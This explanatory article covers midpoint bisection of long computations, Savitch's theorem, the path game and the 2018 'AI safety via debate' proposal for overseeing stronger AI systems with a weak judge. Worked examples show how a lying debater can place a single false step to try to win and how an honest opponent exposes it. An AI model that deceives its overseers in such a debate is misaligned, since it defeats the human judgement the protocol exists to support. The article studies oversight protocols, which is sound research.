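# Midpoint bisection of long computations as a debate protocol

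## Machine states, memory-bounded computation and the debate game

Midpoint bisection is a procedure for settling a disagreement between two debaters about the result of a long computation when the judge has far less computing power than the computation used. One debater names the machine's state halfway through the computation, and the other says which half contains the error. They repeat this on that half until a single step remains, which the judge checks. The procedure comes from computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. It entered AI safety research in 2018 as part of a proposal to train AI systems by having them debate each other in front of a human judge.

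A program runs for 2^100 steps and then prints either 0 or 1. One expert says that it prints 1, and the other says that it prints 0. A computer performing a billion steps a second would need about 40 trillion years to finish the run, roughly three thousand times the age of the universe. Given a full description of the machine at one moment, a judge working by hand can compute its state one step later, but can repeat this only a few times. For now, the theory assumes that the experts can know what the machine does, without specifying how.

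### Configurations and their number

Complexity theory usually models a computer as a Turing machine. The machine has a finite set of control states, one or more tapes divided into cells that each hold a symbol, and a head on each tape that reads and writes one cell at a time. At each step, the machine looks up its current control state and the symbols under its heads in a fixed table, which gives the new control state, the symbols to write, and the direction in which each head moves, by at most one cell. The rest of each tape stays the same, so a single step is easy to check.

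A configuration is a complete record of the machine at one moment: its control state, its head positions and the contents of its memory. Bun's lecture notes *Savitch's Theorem, PSPACE, PSPACE-Completeness* (2023) give the example (q7, 3, 10010), meaning that the machine is in control state q7 with its head on the third cell of a tape that reads 10010. Suppose the machine's rule for reading a 0 in state q7 is to write a 1, move right and enter state q3. The next configuration is then (q3, 4, 10110). This second configuration does not depend on how the machine reached the first, so two runs on the same input that arrive at the same configuration continue in exactly the same way.

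A machine with limited memory has a limited number of configurations. If it has 100 binary memory cells, one head and 50 control states, there are 2^100 ways to fill the cells, 100 positions for the head and 50 possible states, which gives 5,000 × 2^100 configurations. Writing one down takes 113 bits: 100 for the cells, 7 for the head and 6 for the control state. In general, if S bits are enough to write any configuration, there are at most 2^S configurations. Textbooks often use S for the memory alone and state the bound as 2^O(S), where O(S) means "at most a constant times S". The constant accounts for the control state, the head positions and any larger alphabet of symbols, provided S is at least about the logarithm of the input length, since the head's position on the input must also be recorded.

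If a machine whose table always gives exactly one next step enters the same configuration twice, it will repeat the steps between the two visits forever. A run that stops therefore never repeats a configuration. There are only 2^S configurations, so if the disputed run stops after T steps, T is less than 2^S.

Machines can come close to this limit. A program that counts in binary from 0 to 2^100 − 1 and then halts needs 100 bits for its counter and a little more for bookkeeping, yet it runs for at least 2^100 steps. So although the judge could never read the experts' whole disputed run, the machine's state at any step may fit on one line of paper.

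### P, NP and PSPACE

A machine is deterministic if its table gives exactly one next step, so its run is a single chain of configurations. The table of a nondeterministic machine may allow several next steps. In Bun's example, when the machine reads a 0 in state q7, it has a second option: it can leave the 0 in place, move left and enter state q4, so (q7, 3, 10010) can also lead to (q4, 2, 10010). The machine accepts its input if some sequence of choices leads to an accepting configuration, even if every other sequence fails. Nondeterministic machines are a theoretical way to describe search, in which the choices stand for a guess and the rest of the run tests it.

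The configurations of a nondeterministic machine form a directed graph, with an arrow from each configuration to every configuration that may come next. The machine accepts exactly when a path leads from the starting configuration to an accepting one. An accepting path may contain loops, because the machine can return to an earlier configuration and then make a different choice. Removing the loops leaves an accepting path that visits no configuration twice, so a machine that can accept can do so in fewer than 2^S steps.

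The obvious way to simulate a nondeterministic machine deterministically is to try every sequence of choices, but a run of t steps may have 2^t sequences or more. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published faster algorithms for counting the solutions of logical formulas. *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)* (Daniel, 2026) describes how Strassle and Subercaseaux adapted the method to machines. The deterministic simulation now takes 2^O(t/√log t) steps, though the exponent still grows almost as fast as t.

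An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds a constant times some fixed power of the input length n, such as n^2 or n^5. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that deterministic machines can solve in polynomial time. NP is the corresponding class for nondeterministic machines. Equivalently, it is the class of problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a deterministic machine can check in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) illustrates NP with the task of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. The group itself is the proof, and checking it takes 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair. There are far too many sets of 300 users to find such a group by going through them all.

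PSPACE is the class of problems that a deterministic machine can solve with memory polynomial in the input length, however long it runs. By the counting argument above, the run may be exponentially long. P lies inside NP, and NP lies inside PSPACE because memory, unlike time, can be reused. A machine can write down one group of 300 users, check it, erase it and write down the next, so it never holds more than one group.

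Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P. If the classes were equal, the judge would not need the two experts, because some polynomial-time algorithm would predict the output of any run that fits in a small memory, whether it took a thousand steps or 2^100. Most theorists believe that the classes differ, partly because, as Bun notes, if P equalled PSPACE, it would also equal NP, which lies between them.

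The best step so far towards a proof is Williams (2025), *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, which showed that any computation a multitape Turing machine does in t steps can be done with memory proportional to √(t log t). If n^1.9 steps were enough for every problem solvable with memory proportional to n, this simulation would solve all of them with memory of about n^0.95, apart from a slowly growing factor. That would contradict an older theorem that machines with substantially more memory can solve problems that machines with less cannot. The same argument works for any exponent below 2, so some problems solvable in linear memory need very nearly n^2 steps. Separating P from PSPACE would take a much stronger result, that some linear-memory problem cannot be solved in n^k steps for any k. Williams points out that reducing the memory from roughly √t to t^ε for every positive ε would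 be enough.

That was still the position in early December 2026, after AI systems had spent months settling many old problems in the field. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called it the most important complexity result of the year so far, but added that it supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes. A proof that P ≠ NP would also settle the PSPACE question, but specialists disagree about how near one is. Fortnow does not expect to see it in his lifetime, "by man or machine". Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, a blog post written the day after Fortnow's VP ≠ VNP post, reported feeling for the first time that a proof "is not far".

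### The debate game of 2018

A person supervising an AI system more capable than they are faces the same problem as the judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from this problem. People can demonstrate some tasks, and they can judge others that they cannot perform, such as a robot's backflip. In harder cases, an answer's flaws are too subtle for a person to notice unaided, though the person may recognise a flaw once somebody points it out. That criticism may itself contain a mistake that somebody else must point out, and so on. The natural limit of this series is a debate, which the three researchers, then at OpenAI, turned into a game.

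Both agents see a question, and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the question, answers and statements and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, so neither agent benefits from going easy on the other. A human judge might work from an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that experiments are needed to determine whether this holds in a given setting.

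"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. Neither of them lists all the merits of Alaska and Bali, let alone of everywhere else. If Alice had switched to Hawaii instead of raising the passport, she would have conceded that Bali beats Alaska, and she should lose. The full case for the right answer is an enormous tree of points, counterpoints and replies, and a debate follows one path through it. When both sides play as well as possible, the outcome of that path is evidence about the whole tree, much as a novice can learn something about an opening move in Go from a single game between two strong players.

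To find out how much such a game could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and put no limit on the debaters' computing power. Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no" on a yes-or-no question. If the debaters say nothing, the judge can settle only questions in P. If Alice may make one statement, the game reaches NP, because she can offer a proof for the judge to check. For example, to prove that Facebook has a group of 300 mutual friends, she names them and the judge looks up each pair. Letting Bob reply extends the range to questions such as whether the largest group of mutual friends has exactly 300 members. Alice names 300 people, Bob names a group of 301 if there is one, and the judge checks both lists, so Alice can be sure of winning if and only if 300 is the true maximum. Debates with a larger fixed number of statements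 reach higher levels of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that starts from P and NP.

Optimal play in a debate with polynomially many statements can solve any problem in PSPACE, given a suitable polynomial-time judge (Theorem 1 of the paper). "Polynomially many" means that a fixed power of the question's length bounds the number of statements. "Solves" means that Alice can force a win on exactly those questions whose answer is "yes". The judge depends on the problem but not on the particular question, so the answer cannot be built into the judge. Among the problems the theorem covers, Irving and colleagues list perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and the simulation of a physical process for an exponential number of steps, provided that a description of its state stays small. The disputed run of 2^100 steps is a case of the same kind.

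Debates of this form decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. The upper bound holds because a machine with polynomial memory can work out which side wins under best play. It plays through every possible debate, one line at a time, keeping only the current line and a few notes on who wins from each point in it.

The theorem establishes what a judge can decide when both debaters play optimally, but for many problems in PSPACE no known method would let any real system play that way. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only" and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They conclude more narrowly that, in theory at least, the supervisor's weakness need not limit a trained system.

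The two-sentence proof cites a theorem in Michael Sipser's textbook that every problem in PSPACE can be written as a quantified formula, a chain of alternating "there exists" and "for all" clauses that ends in a condition checkable in polynomial time. Alice's statements fill in the "there exists" clauses, Bob's fill in the "for all" clauses, and the judge checks the condition. For simulations, the same section of the paper sketches a more direct method, in which Alice names midpoints of the run and Bob picks which half to dispute until their disagreement is narrowed to a single step. According to a footnote, this method works only when the simulation is deterministic.

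## Savitch's midpoint recursion and the game inside it

The midpoint method that Irving and colleagues sketched for simulations is almost fifty years older than their paper. Walter Savitch published it in 1970, in *Relationships Between Nondeterministic and Deterministic Tape Complexities*, as the solution to a problem about memory. A nondeterministic machine may guess and a deterministic one may not, so how much extra memory does the deterministic machine need to do the same work? Savitch proved that it never needs more than the square:

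NSPACE(S) ⊆ DSPACE(S²) for every S ≥ log n.

NSPACE(S) is the class of problems that nondeterministic machines can solve with memory proportional to S, where S is a function of the input length n. DSPACE(S²) is the class that deterministic machines can solve with memory proportional to S². The proof also assumes that a machine can compute S using at most S memory. Ladha (2023) points out in the lecture notes *Savitch's Theorem* that most obvious functions meet this condition.

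Because the square of a polynomial is still a polynomial, NPSPACE, the nondeterministic counterpart of PSPACE, is the same class as PSPACE. For example, if a nondeterministic machine solves a problem with n³ cells of memory, a deterministic machine can solve it with about n⁶. The corresponding question for time is P versus NP. The algorithms of October 2026 that sped up the simulation of nondeterministic time also refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about how slow any algorithm for the NP-complete problem 3-SAT must be. But the new running time, which Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives as roughly 2 to the power n log log n/√log n, is still far above any polynomial.

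Savitch was a graduate student of Stephen Cook's at the time, and the theorem was his thesis. Richard Lipton's blog post *Savitch's Theorem* (2009) reconstructs its origin from conversations with the people involved. In 1965 Philip Lewis, Richard Stearns and Juris Hartmanis had shown that log² n memory is enough to recognise any context-free language, the kind that a programming language's grammar describes. Their proof had to keep track of a stack of up to n symbols in that small memory. Savitch saw that their method for handling the stack did not depend on grammars and would work for any nondeterministic machine. He and Cook telephoned Hartmanis, praised the 1965 result and asked some technical questions. Hartmanis understood what he had missed only when he saw their paper. In 1972 Savitch reviewed the 1965 article and found its proof hard to read, but added that "the reader with perseverance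 will be rewarded for his effort."

### The procedure

In the University of Washington's *Lecture 29*, the machine erases its tape and returns to the left end before it accepts, so a search for an accepting path has only one possible final configuration. The procedure Reach(u, v, k) determines whether a path of at most 2^k steps leads from u to v.

```
Reach(u, v, k):
    if k = 0:
        return true if u = v, or if the machine can go from u to v in one step
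        otherwise return false
    for every configuration m:
        if Reach(u, m, k-1) and Reach(m, v, k-1):
            return true
    return false
```

The loop works because any path from u to v of at most 2^k steps has a configuration m near its middle that splits it into two parts of at most 2^(k−1) steps each. Conversely, any two such parts that meet at m form a path of at most 2^k steps. Since m is not known in advance, the procedure tries every configuration that the machine's memory could hold, including many that the machine never enters.

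To decide whether the machine accepts, the algorithm calls Reach on the starting and accepting configurations with k = S. This k is large enough because an accepting path without loops has fewer than 2^S steps.

### Memory and running time

Each unfinished call stores u, v, the current midpoint m, the number k and which half it is working on. This takes O(S) bits, since u, v and m are configurations of S bits each and the rest takes only a few more. The calls are nested at most k + 1 deep, because k drops by one at each level. If the path has length at most T, k starts at log T rounded up, so the total space is O(S log T). Since T is below 2^S, this is at most O(S²).

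The two calls inside the loop must run one after the other. When Reach(u, m, k−1) finishes, only its answer matters, so Reach(m, v, k−1) can overwrite everything else it wrote. As Ladha puts it, when an algorithm finishes, "you get the space back". If M(k) is the memory that a call at level k needs and N(k) the number of one-step checks it may make, then

M(k) = M(k−1) + O(S),

N(k) ≤ 2 · 2^S · N(k−1).

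Each level of recursion adds a fixed amount of memory and multiplies the time by up to 2^(S+1). After k levels, the procedure may have made 2^((S+1)k) checks, or 2^(S²+S) when k = S.

For a nondeterministic version of the earlier 100-cell machine, whose configurations take 113 bits, Reach starts at k = 113. Each call's record takes 347 bits: 339 for three configurations, 7 for k and 1 for which half is being checked. The 114 nested records take 39,558 bits, slightly under 5 kilobytes. But the number of checks may reach 2^12,882, which has 3,878 digits. An accepting path without loops has fewer than 2^113 steps, which has 35 digits.

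Breadth-first search is far quicker. It marks every configuration the machine can reach from the first in one step, then in two, and so on, finishing in 2^O(S) steps. But it needs a mark for every configuration, about 10^34 bits in this example. No known algorithm is both fast and low in memory use. For a graph with n vertices, *Frontier Space-Time Algorithms Using Only Full Memory* (2026) gives Savitch's figures as O(log² n) memory and n^O(log n) time. The best memory bound known for a polynomial-time algorithm on general directed graphs is n/2^Θ(√log n), only slightly less than n.

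### A trace on five vertices

An example graph has vertices A, B, C, D and E and the arrows A→B, B→C, C→D, D→E and C→A. The only path from A to E that repeats no vertex has four steps, so the call is Reach(A, E, 2). The procedure tries the midpoints in alphabetical order.

| Midpoint m | From A to m in at most 2 steps? | From m to E in at most 2 steps? | One-step checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes, A is already there | no | 9 |
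| B | yes, A→B | no, it takes 3 | 9 |
| C | yes, A→B→C | yes, C→D→E | 11 |

The procedure returns "true" after 29 checks and never tries D or E. B lies on the path but is too far from the middle to serve as the midpoint. Every call has a step limit, so the procedure can't run forever around the cycle A→B→C→A, as a careless search could.

During the last of the 29 checks, the memory holds three records. The outermost call is looking for a path from A to E and is on the second half of its attempt with C. Inside it, a call is looking for a path from C to E and is on the second half of its attempt with D. The innermost call is checking the arrow from D to E. The memory no longer holds the failed attempts with A and B, or the route from A to C that the procedure just found. To output the full path, the procedure would have to find that route again.

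Reversing the arrow C→D makes E unreachable from A. The procedure then has to try all five midpoints before it returns "false", after 43 checks.

### The path game

The University of Washington lecture turns the same recursion into a two-player game on a directed graph. Two markers, s and t, stand on vertices. Player I claims to have a path from s to t, and Player II doubts it. In each round, Player I places a marker m on a vertex that the path supposedly passes through. Player II then chooses which half to doubt by moving t to m, which leaves the stretch from s to m, or moving s to m, which leaves the stretch from m to t. After k rounds, Player I wins if s and t are on the same vertex or an arrow leads from s to t. Otherwise, Player II wins.

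Player I can force a win exactly when a path of at most 2^k steps leads from s to t.

Suppose there is such a path, with l steps. Player I names the vertex l/2 steps along it, rounding down if l is odd. Neither half is then longer than 2^(k−1) steps, so whichever half Player II picks, Player I still has a path short enough for the remaining rounds. After k rounds the path has at most 2^0 = 1 step, and Player I wins.

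Suppose there is no such path. Whatever m Player I names, at least one half has no path of at most 2^(k−1) steps, because two such paths would join into one of at most 2^k. Player II picks a half with no such path, and can do the same in every later round. At the end, no path of at most one step leads from s to t, so the markers stand on different vertices with no arrow from s to t, and Player II wins.

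The lecture uses a graph with 2^k + 1 vertices. A path that visits no vertex twice has at most 2^k steps, so if one vertex can't be reached from another in 2^k steps or fewer, it can't be reached at all.

On the five-vertex graph with its original arrows, Player I wins the two-round game by naming C. If Player II doubts the stretch from C to E, Player I names D, and both C→D and D→E are arrows. Any other first move loses. For example, if Player I names D, which is also on the path, Player II doubts the stretch from A to D. That stretch takes three steps, and the one remaining round allows only two. Player I must therefore know where the middle of the path is, as well as having a path. If the arrow between C and D is reversed, Player II wins against every opening. When Player I names C, for instance, Player II doubts the stretch from C to E, because the one from A to C is still true.

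### The algorithm as a search of the game tree

The possible plays of a game form a tree. Its root is the starting position, each branch is a move, and each leaf is a finished game. We can find out who wins under best play by working backwards from the leaves. A position is a win for Player I if it is Player I's turn and at least one move leads to a win for Player I, or if it is Player II's turn and every move does.

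Reach carries out this calculation. Its loop over m tries Player I's moves and stops at the first that works. The "and" between the two inner calls accounts for Player II's two moves, since Player I must be able to defend whichever half Player II picks. The check at k = 0 determines who won the finished game. Reach(s, t, k) therefore returns "true" exactly when Player I has a winning strategy.

Reach searches depth first, following one line of play to the end and then stepping back to the last position with an untried move. Like the search through every possible debate, it keeps only one line of play in memory at a time. The full tree for the two-round game on five vertices has 100 leaves, because each round offers five midpoints and two halves. Reach needed only 43 checks to establish that Player II wins, because it skips the second half when the first fails.

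The lecture lists three conditions under which a machine with polynomial memory can work out the winner of a game: positions have polynomial size, the game lasts polynomially many moves, and each position offers only polynomially many moves. When the vertices are a machine's configurations, the path game breaks the last condition, since Player I has up to 2^S moves in each round. The search still fits in polynomial memory because it stores only one of these moves at a time, and a move takes only S bits.

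For the 113-bit machine, one game lasts 113 rounds. In each round Player I names a configuration (113 bits) and Player II names a half (one bit), so a full record of the game takes 12,882 bits. Savitch's algorithm may have to go through all of the up to 2^12,882 possible records. A spectator watches only one game and checks one step of the machine at the end. If both players play as well as possible, the winner is the same one the whole search would have found. The spectator therefore avoids a search too large to carry out, but has to trust the players' skill.

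Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer turned this into a general theorem about alternating machines, in which two players take turns making the machine's choices, one wanting it to accept and the other wanting it to reject. Lance Fortnow recounts in Computational Complexity's *Favorite Theorems* (2005) that they used a modified form of Savitch's algorithm to show that such a machine can solve any problem in PSPACE in polynomial time. He adds that this connection led to proofs that many games are PSPACE-complete, meaning that they are as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

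Nobody would use Savitch's algorithm on a deterministic machine, because running the machine directly takes S bits of memory and T steps. The game is still useful there, because the spectator has time to follow the 113 rounds but not to run T steps.

### The quadratic bound since 1970

The debate game works the same way whether the exponent is 2, 1.5 or 10, because any fixed power of a polynomial is a polynomial. The exponent measures how much memory it takes to simulate nondeterminism deterministically, and nobody has lowered it below 2 for machines in general. *Collapsing Catalytic Classes* (Koucký, Pyne and colleagues, 2025) states that Savitch's theorem "remains the best known simulation for non-determinism to date". It was still the best known result in August 2026, according to the status page *Directed st-connectivity in o(log^2 n) space*. The latest papers on the subject, *Breaking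 the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (Asadulaev, October 2026) and *Connectivity in a New Bounded-Space Dynamic Model* (November 2026), give the same figure.

Nor has anyone shown that the square is necessary. The only known lower bound for general machines is trivial: a deterministic machine needs at least about as much memory as the nondeterministic machine it simulates. The true exponent could therefore be anywhere from 1 to 2. Researchers have proved Savitch's method nearly optimal in restricted models of computation, such as one where an algorithm can only move a few markers along a graph's arrows or jump them onto each other. In 2009 Lipton called the lack of progress "one of the biggest embarrassments of complexity theory". He doubted that the square was the best possible but had no idea how to improve it.

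Researchers usually attack the problem at its smallest scale, where a machine has only O(log n) bits of memory. L is the class of problems that deterministic machines can solve with that much memory, and NL is the corresponding class for nondeterministic machines. Deciding whether a directed graph with n vertices has a path from s to t is as hard as any problem in NL. Savitch's recursion solves this with log n levels of O(log n) bits each. An algorithm using substantially less than log² n bits would improve the theorem for every S, because the configurations of a larger machine form a graph with 2^S vertices, and the logarithm of 2^S is S.

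Computational Complexity describes the memory that an improvement on Savitch's method would have to save. Suppose we add an arrow from u to v wherever a path of at most two steps connects them in the original graph. If we do the same to the new graph, its arrows represent paths of at most four steps in the original. After log n rounds, there is an arrow from s to t if and only if t can be reached from s. For each round, Savitch's method uses O(log n) extra bits of memory, enough to store the name of one midpoint.

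For undirected graphs, whose edges can be travelled both ways, Omer Reingold found a weaker kind of round that needs only a constant number of bits. Earlier work had already lowered the memory bound for these graphs from log² n to log^1.5 n in 1992, then to log^(4/3) n and to log n · log log n. Reingold lowered it to O(log n), the best possible. His method relies on properties of undirected graphs that directed graphs lack.

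#### Random machines: L = RL = BPL

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved that L = RL = BPL, which means that a machine with O(log n) memory can solve no more problems with coin tosses than without them. RL is the class of problems that such a machine can solve with coin tosses when it may err only by missing a "yes", and BPL allows errors in both directions. The best earlier deterministic simulation of these randomized machines used slightly less than log^1.5 n bits. Fortnow reported the theorem in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), and Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) noted that by the middle of the month OpenAI had added a proof in the proof-checking language Lean. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science from the same release, none of which is about reachability in directed graphs.

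Randomness and nondeterminism differ in how many sequences of choices must succeed. On a "yes" input, a machine for RL must accept for at least half of all coin tosses, while a nondeterministic machine needs only one successful sequence among exponentially many. A random walk works well on an undirected graph with n vertices, because on average it visits every vertex it can reach within about n³ steps. But on a directed chain of 100 vertices, where every vertex has one arrow to the next and one back to the start, a random walker reaches the end only after 99 correct choices in a row, which takes about 2^100 steps on average.

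The definitions of RL and BPL exclude such long walks. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), which examines OpenAI's proofs, notes that the Lean statement covers only machines that halt in polynomial time for every outcome of their coin flips. Without this limit, a machine could restart its random walk until it found the path, keeping rough track of time by waiting for a long run of heads. Such machines can solve every problem in NL. The theorem therefore does not improve Savitch's bound by itself. It would do so only if somebody also showed that a random machine can solve directed reachability in polynomial time.

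#### Machines with one accepting path: NL = UL

UL is the class of problems that nondeterministic machines with O(log n) memory can solve with at most one accepting path on every input. In *NL = UL*, published on 20 November 2026, William Hoza proved that every problem in NL has such a machine. Before that, the equality had been proved only under unproven assumptions about circuits.

The method weights the vertices so that the lightest path to each is unique. Random weights would do this, but the machine has no room to store them. Hoza instead uses a small family of weightings that the machine can try one after another, recomputing each from a short seed. Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *LogCFL = UAuxPDA(O(log n), poly(n))*, explain that he divides the graph into numbered layers and, for any stretch of a path, gives priority to the layer whose number is divisible by the highest power of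 2. Between layers 0 and 16, that is layer 8. Next come layers 4 and 12, then 2, 6, 10 and 14, the order in which repeated halving produces midpoints.

Pavan and Vinodchandran extended the method to LogCFL, using an argument that the AI model GPT Astra 6.2 found. LogCFL is the class of problems that a machine with O(log n) memory can convert into questions about context-free languages. These problems correspond to circuits in which an OR gate may have any number of inputs and an AND gate has at most two. The path game's tree has the same shape, with many midpoints to choose from and two halves to defend.

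NL = UL does not lower Savitch's bound either, although it comes close to a result that would. In 1998 Eric Allender and Klaus-Jörn Lange found a simulation that uses O(log² n/log log n) bits, slightly fewer than Savitch's, for machines that can reach each of their configurations in at most one way. Asadulaev extended this saving to a problem in which the algorithm must itself verify that the graph has few paths. A machine for UL need not meet Allender and Lange's condition, because it may reach the same configuration in many ways as long as only one path ends in acceptance. If somebody proved that every problem in NL has a machine that meets the condition, their simulation would give the first improvement on Savitch's bound since 1970.

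## The bisection debate step by step

The path game is simpler when the machine is deterministic, because each moment of the run has only one correct configuration. Irving and colleagues used this case for their debate about simulations, but their one-sentence description leaves out a few rules that a working protocol needs.

### The rules

Suppose Alice says the machine's answer is "yes" and Bob says it is "no". The run takes T steps, where T is a power of two.

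1. The judge works out the starting configuration from the input. Alice writes down the configuration that she says the machine reaches after T steps. The judge checks that it gives the answer "yes". If it does not, Bob wins at once.
2. Alice names the configuration halfway through the disputed interval, which at first is the whole run.
3. Bob picks the half that he says is wrong, and this half becomes the disputed interval.
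4. Alice and Bob go on naming midpoints and picking halves until the interval is one step long.
5. The judge applies the machine's transition rule to the configuration at the left end. If the result matches the configuration at the right end, Alice wins. Otherwise Bob wins.

The judge has to check both ends of the run. If Alice could choose the start, she would pick a configuration from which the machine reaches "yes", and Bob would find no false step to attack. If the judge ignored the end, Alice could claim "yes", defend the true final configuration, whose output is "no", and still win the debate.

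A debater who stops responding must lose, because otherwise a liar could avoid defeat by stalling. TrueBit, a system for settling disputes about outsourced computations on the Ethereum blockchain, sets a deadline for every move. Under the rules in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019), whoever misses a deadline loses immediately.

In most runs, the number of steps is not a power of two. The usual remedy is to pad the run by letting the halted machine repeat its last configuration. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) defines the end of a computation as a state that the step function leaves unchanged. A run of 1,000 steps then counts as one of 1,024, and the debate takes 10 rounds. *opML* (2024), a protocol for disputes about machine-learning computations, avoids padding by rounding the midpoint down when an interval has an odd length. For n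 steps it needs log₂ n rounds, rounded up. This is also 10 for 1,000 steps, so padding adds no rounds.

Padding also helps when the judge does not know how long the run is. A run that stops has fewer than 2^S steps, so the judge can set T to 2^S and allow S rounds. If the machine never stops, it never gives an answer, so any final configuration with the answer "yes" is false.

### An example with eight steps

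In this example, the machine's whole configuration is a number x from 0 to 15, so S is 4 bits. Each step replaces x with (5x + 3) mod 16. The machine starts at 1 and runs for eight steps, and the question is whether it ends on a number above 10. It ends on 9, so the right answer is "no". Alice says "yes" and claims the last number is 13.

| | x0 | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | x5 | x6 | x7 | x8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
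| True run | 1 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 12 | 15 | 14 | 9 |
| Alice's version | 1 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 13 |

Alice's version follows the rule at every step except the one from x3 to x4. The judge sees only the numbers Alice names during the debate, not either row of the table.

| Round | Disputed interval | Alice names | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | from x0 = 1 to x8 = 13 | x4 = 9, which is false | the first half |
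| 2 | from x0 = 1 to x4 = 9 | x2 = 11, which is true | the second half |
| 3 | from x2 = 11 to x4 = 9 | x3 = 10, which is true | the second half |

After three rounds, Alice is committed to the claim that the machine goes from 10 to 9 in one step. The judge computes 5 × 10 + 3 = 53, which leaves a remainder of 5 rather than 9, so Bob wins.

Alice found 9, her first midpoint, by working backwards from 13. A machine that started at 9 would go to 0, 3, 2 and then 13, so the second half of her version contains no error. If Bob had challenged that half, Alice could have named 3 as the next midpoint and then 0 or 2, depending on which half he challenged next. Any step the judge checked would have been correct, and Alice would have won with a false answer.

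Alice could also have placed the false step elsewhere. Suppose that in round 2 she names x2 = 15, because 15 leads to 14 and then to 9. Bob now challenges the first half, from 1 to 15. Alice truthfully names x1 = 8, Bob challenges the step from 8 to 15, and the judge computes 11. Her answers give the position of the false step in binary, if we write 0 for a false midpoint and 1 for a true one. In the debate in the table, she gave a false midpoint and then two true ones, which makes 011, or 3, and the false step was the one leaving x3. In the other debate, her answers make 001, or 1, and the false step was the one leaving x1. Alice can place the false step at any of the eight steps in this way, but she can't avoid having one.

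### Why an honest debater can always win

Call a configuration true if the machine really is in it at the moment in question, and false otherwise. Suppose the right answer is "no". When the debate starts, the left end of the interval is true, because the judge worked it out from the input. The right end is false, because it gives the answer "yes". Bob can keep the left end true and the right end false throughout the debate:

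- If Alice's midpoint is false, he challenges the first half. It starts at the old left end, which is true, and ends at the midpoint, which is false.
- If Alice's midpoint is true, he challenges the second half. It starts at the midpoint, which is true, and ends at the old right end, which is false.

After log₂ T rounds, the interval is one step long, with a true configuration on the left and a false one on the right. The judge applies the transition rule to the left configuration and gets the true next configuration. This differs from the one on the right, so Bob wins.

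Now suppose the right answer is "yes" and Alice names only true configurations. Whichever half Bob picks, the configurations at both ends are true. When the judge computes the final step, the result matches what Alice wrote, so she wins no matter what Bob challenges. Alice can therefore force a win exactly when the answer is "yes", so the debate solves the problem.

The proof relies on determinism, because a deterministic machine has only one true configuration at each moment. Bob only has to compare Alice's midpoint with the true configuration at that moment, and never has to work out where the machine would go from a configuration it did not enter. On a graph with several paths, Player II can judge a midpoint only by finding out whether a short enough path exists on each side of it.

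Alice has to be truthful at every turn, even when her answer is correct. Suppose she correctly claims that x8 = 9 but falsely claims that x4 = 7. Bob challenges the first half, which starts at a true value and ends at a false one, and can win as before. In this example he could also win by challenging the second half, because a machine that starts at 7 reaches 11 after four steps, not 9. But many machines can reach the same configuration from different ones. For example, a machine that erases its tape before it halts may reach the same final configuration from a false midpoint as from the true one. The second half would then contain no error, so Bob should always challenge the first half when the midpoint is false.

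Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum (2020), in *Constant-Round Interactive Proofs for Delegating Computation*, call a proof system "unambiguous" if a prover who departs from the one successful strategy will probably fail, even if the statement is true. The bisection debate has this property when Bob plays well, so a party can lose even with a correct answer. This matters most in disputes among many parties. Nehab and Teixeira considered a knockout tournament in which each match is a bisection between two parties. A dishonest party can enter with the correct final state, lie about a midpoint and lose on purpose. An honest party therefore cannot rely on another party with the same final answer to play on its behalf.

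### Why the judge needs Bob

Suppose Bob is absent and the judge picks each half by tossing a coin. Alice uses her version of the eight-step run, which contains one false step. Each toss has an even chance of keeping that step in the interval, so the judge reaches it with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. A run of T steps takes log₂ T tosses, so the probability is 1/T.

Alice can always arrange to have only one false step. The easiest way is to lie only about the final configuration, which makes the last step the false one. With 2^100 steps, the judge then has a 1 in 2^100 chance of catching her. To have an even chance, the judge would need to repeat the coin-tossing debate about 0.7 × 2^100 times, which is no better than running the machine.

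Reingold and colleagues met the same obstacle when they designed proofs with a single untrusted prover and no opponent. Their prover cuts a long computation into segments by sending the intermediate configurations. Checking every segment separately saves the verifier no work, and checking a few at random will probably miss the false one if there is only one. They developed a method for checking many segments together with much less work than checking each one separately. The resulting proofs take a constant number of rounds for any computation that runs in polynomial time and uses a small enough polynomial amount of memory. In a debate, Bob can replace this method by sending one bit per round because he knows which of Alice's configurations are true.

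### The cost to the judge

The debate takes log₂ T rounds. In each one Alice writes a configuration of S bits and Bob writes one bit, so the transcript is about S log₂ T bits long. The judge checks one step of the machine, however long the run was.

For a run of 2^100 steps on a machine whose configurations take 113 bits, the debate lasts 100 rounds. Alice writes 101 configurations, including the final one, and Bob writes 100 bits. Together they write 11,513 bits, or about 1.4 kilobytes.

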